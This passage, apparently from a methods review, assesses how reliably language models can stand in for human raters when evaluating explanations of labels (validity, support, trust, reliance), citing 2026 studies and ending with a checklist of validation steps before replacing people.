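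In one study, 16 people had ten minutes to look for questionable explanations or scores. They found an average of 2.4 with an interactive display and 1.7 with a spreadsheet. Nobody checked whether these were real errors or compared the scores with human ratings. The study still suggests that evaluators should be able to see the evidence behind each automatic score.

### What a model can judge

A capable model can often classify the input itself, so label correctness looks like the easiest question to give to a model, and doing so can help when there is no trusted label. But the model's own accuracy is irrelevant if the purpose is to find out whether explanations help people spot wrong labels. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, where they used 14 models as stand-ins for participants in earlier studies. On one text-classification task, the models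 did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers, and the researchers moved the task to an appendix.

When rating validity, a model can draw on wide knowledge and check each claim separately. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a model's factuality scores for 100 answers to multi-step questions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.69 on ACORN, because the answers weren't explanations of labels.

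*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested explanations of why a rule system had refused a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for refusal. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced its assets in response would be refused again. Three language models rated 2,800 explanations on whether the stated reasons were true, and gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly separated explanations that named a real reason from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.56.

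The same models did much better at judging whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved. The AUC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The correct answers came from the rules, so disagreement among human raters can't explain the differences. A model may therefore be reliable on one question and nearly useless on another about the same text, and its reliability on a question may not carry over to other models.

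Language models can rate support fairly well, since it concerns the link between two pieces of text. Support was one of GPT-4o's best criteria on ACORN. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), models and 12 people also agreed well on whether explanations of software failures gave causes and useful actions, but less well on whether they were brief. Specialist subjects can be harder. When Namazov and colleagues asked models whether passages from court cases supported a finding, the models' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, but the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate.

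Trust ratings are different because a language model has no use for the labels and loses nothing if one is wrong. Its answer to "Would you use this label without checking it?" is at best a prediction of what people would answer, and the evidence for such predictions is weak. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had 48 people rate the trustworthiness and coherence of models' explanations. The people agreed well with one another (alpha was 0.71 for written explanations), but judge models' ratings had weak or negative correlations with theirs, none of them statistically significant.

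Language models are not reliable substitutes for observing people's reliance on AI either. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used language models to repeat a study in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the answer up. One small model always chose to look it up, while another usually relied on the AI even when its answer sounded unsure. The closest model missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6. The study used older open models, so current models might do better.

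Kenny and colleagues are more hopeful and recommend models as a complement to user testing, for instance to choose which explanations to try on people. In their adaptation of a reliance study, the models' ranking of three conditions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. But with three conditions and no ties, the correlation for a single ranking can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the human one exactly. The study also ranked the conditions by the accuracy of the final answers, not by how often anyone followed the advice.

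### Cost and consistency

The case for models is strongest when there are many items. ACORN's raters earned 25 cents per explanation, so at that rate five ratings of each of the 3,500 explanations would cost about $4,400 before fees. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the cost of extra model responses as negligible, but it also found that models could reproduce the direction of an effect in a human experiment without reliably reproducing its size.

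A language model doesn't get tired, and it can rate each item in a separate session with no memory of the others. It could rate all eight versions of the dolphin item this way, whereas a person would remember the earlier versions. It can also answer the validity question without having seen the label.

However, models can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models agreed with one another more than three people did on how comprehensive some legal reasoning was (alpha was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the people). Yet each model's correlation with the average human rating was only 0.16 to 0.33. These correlations may be low partly because the human ratings are noisy. With an alpha of 0.09, even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three people's ratings.

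A model's answer to one question can also influence its answer to the next. When GPT-6 Luna rated an explanation's quality just after judging whether its advice would work, the quality rating identified working advice with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC fell to 0.89 when Arunkumar asked about quality alone. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to judge one criterion at a time. People may be more prone to this influence than models. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which compared ratings of several qualities of the same essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two trained human raters. Separate questions are still safer for telling validity from support, even though ACORN's models matched people best when they answered everything at once.

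### Checks before replacing people

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, showed that small changes of wording that alter a question's meaning can produce large gaps between models' answers and people's. They conclude that researchers must test a model against human responses for every new application. For explanation ratings, an evaluator could do this as follows:

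- Have several people rate a random sample of the explanations, with enough wrong labels to analyse separately. Use different items to choose the prompt. With 100 items, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.79, and with 30 items it runs from about 0.45 to 0.85.
- Compare the model with people on each question, and set the required level of agreement in advance. Human agreement on that question is a useful benchmark.
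- Compare the ratings themselves as well as their order. In *EuroExec* (2026), a model's scores correlated strongly with human ones although it overrated the best outputs and underrated the worst.
- Include statements known to be true or false, and pairs of items that differ in only one property, as in the test for human raters.
- Repeat the ratings with the options in a different order and with a model from another company. When Karadag and colleagues asked models to choose between two explanations, swapping their positions changed between 17% and 33% of the choices.
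- Record the exact model version and repeat the checks after any update, because companies can change the models they host.

If the model passes on validity and support but fails on trust, it can rate the first two for the whole set while people rate trust for a smaller sample. People should also check the items where the model's answer changes between runs and a random sample of the rest, since a model can make the same mistake in every run.
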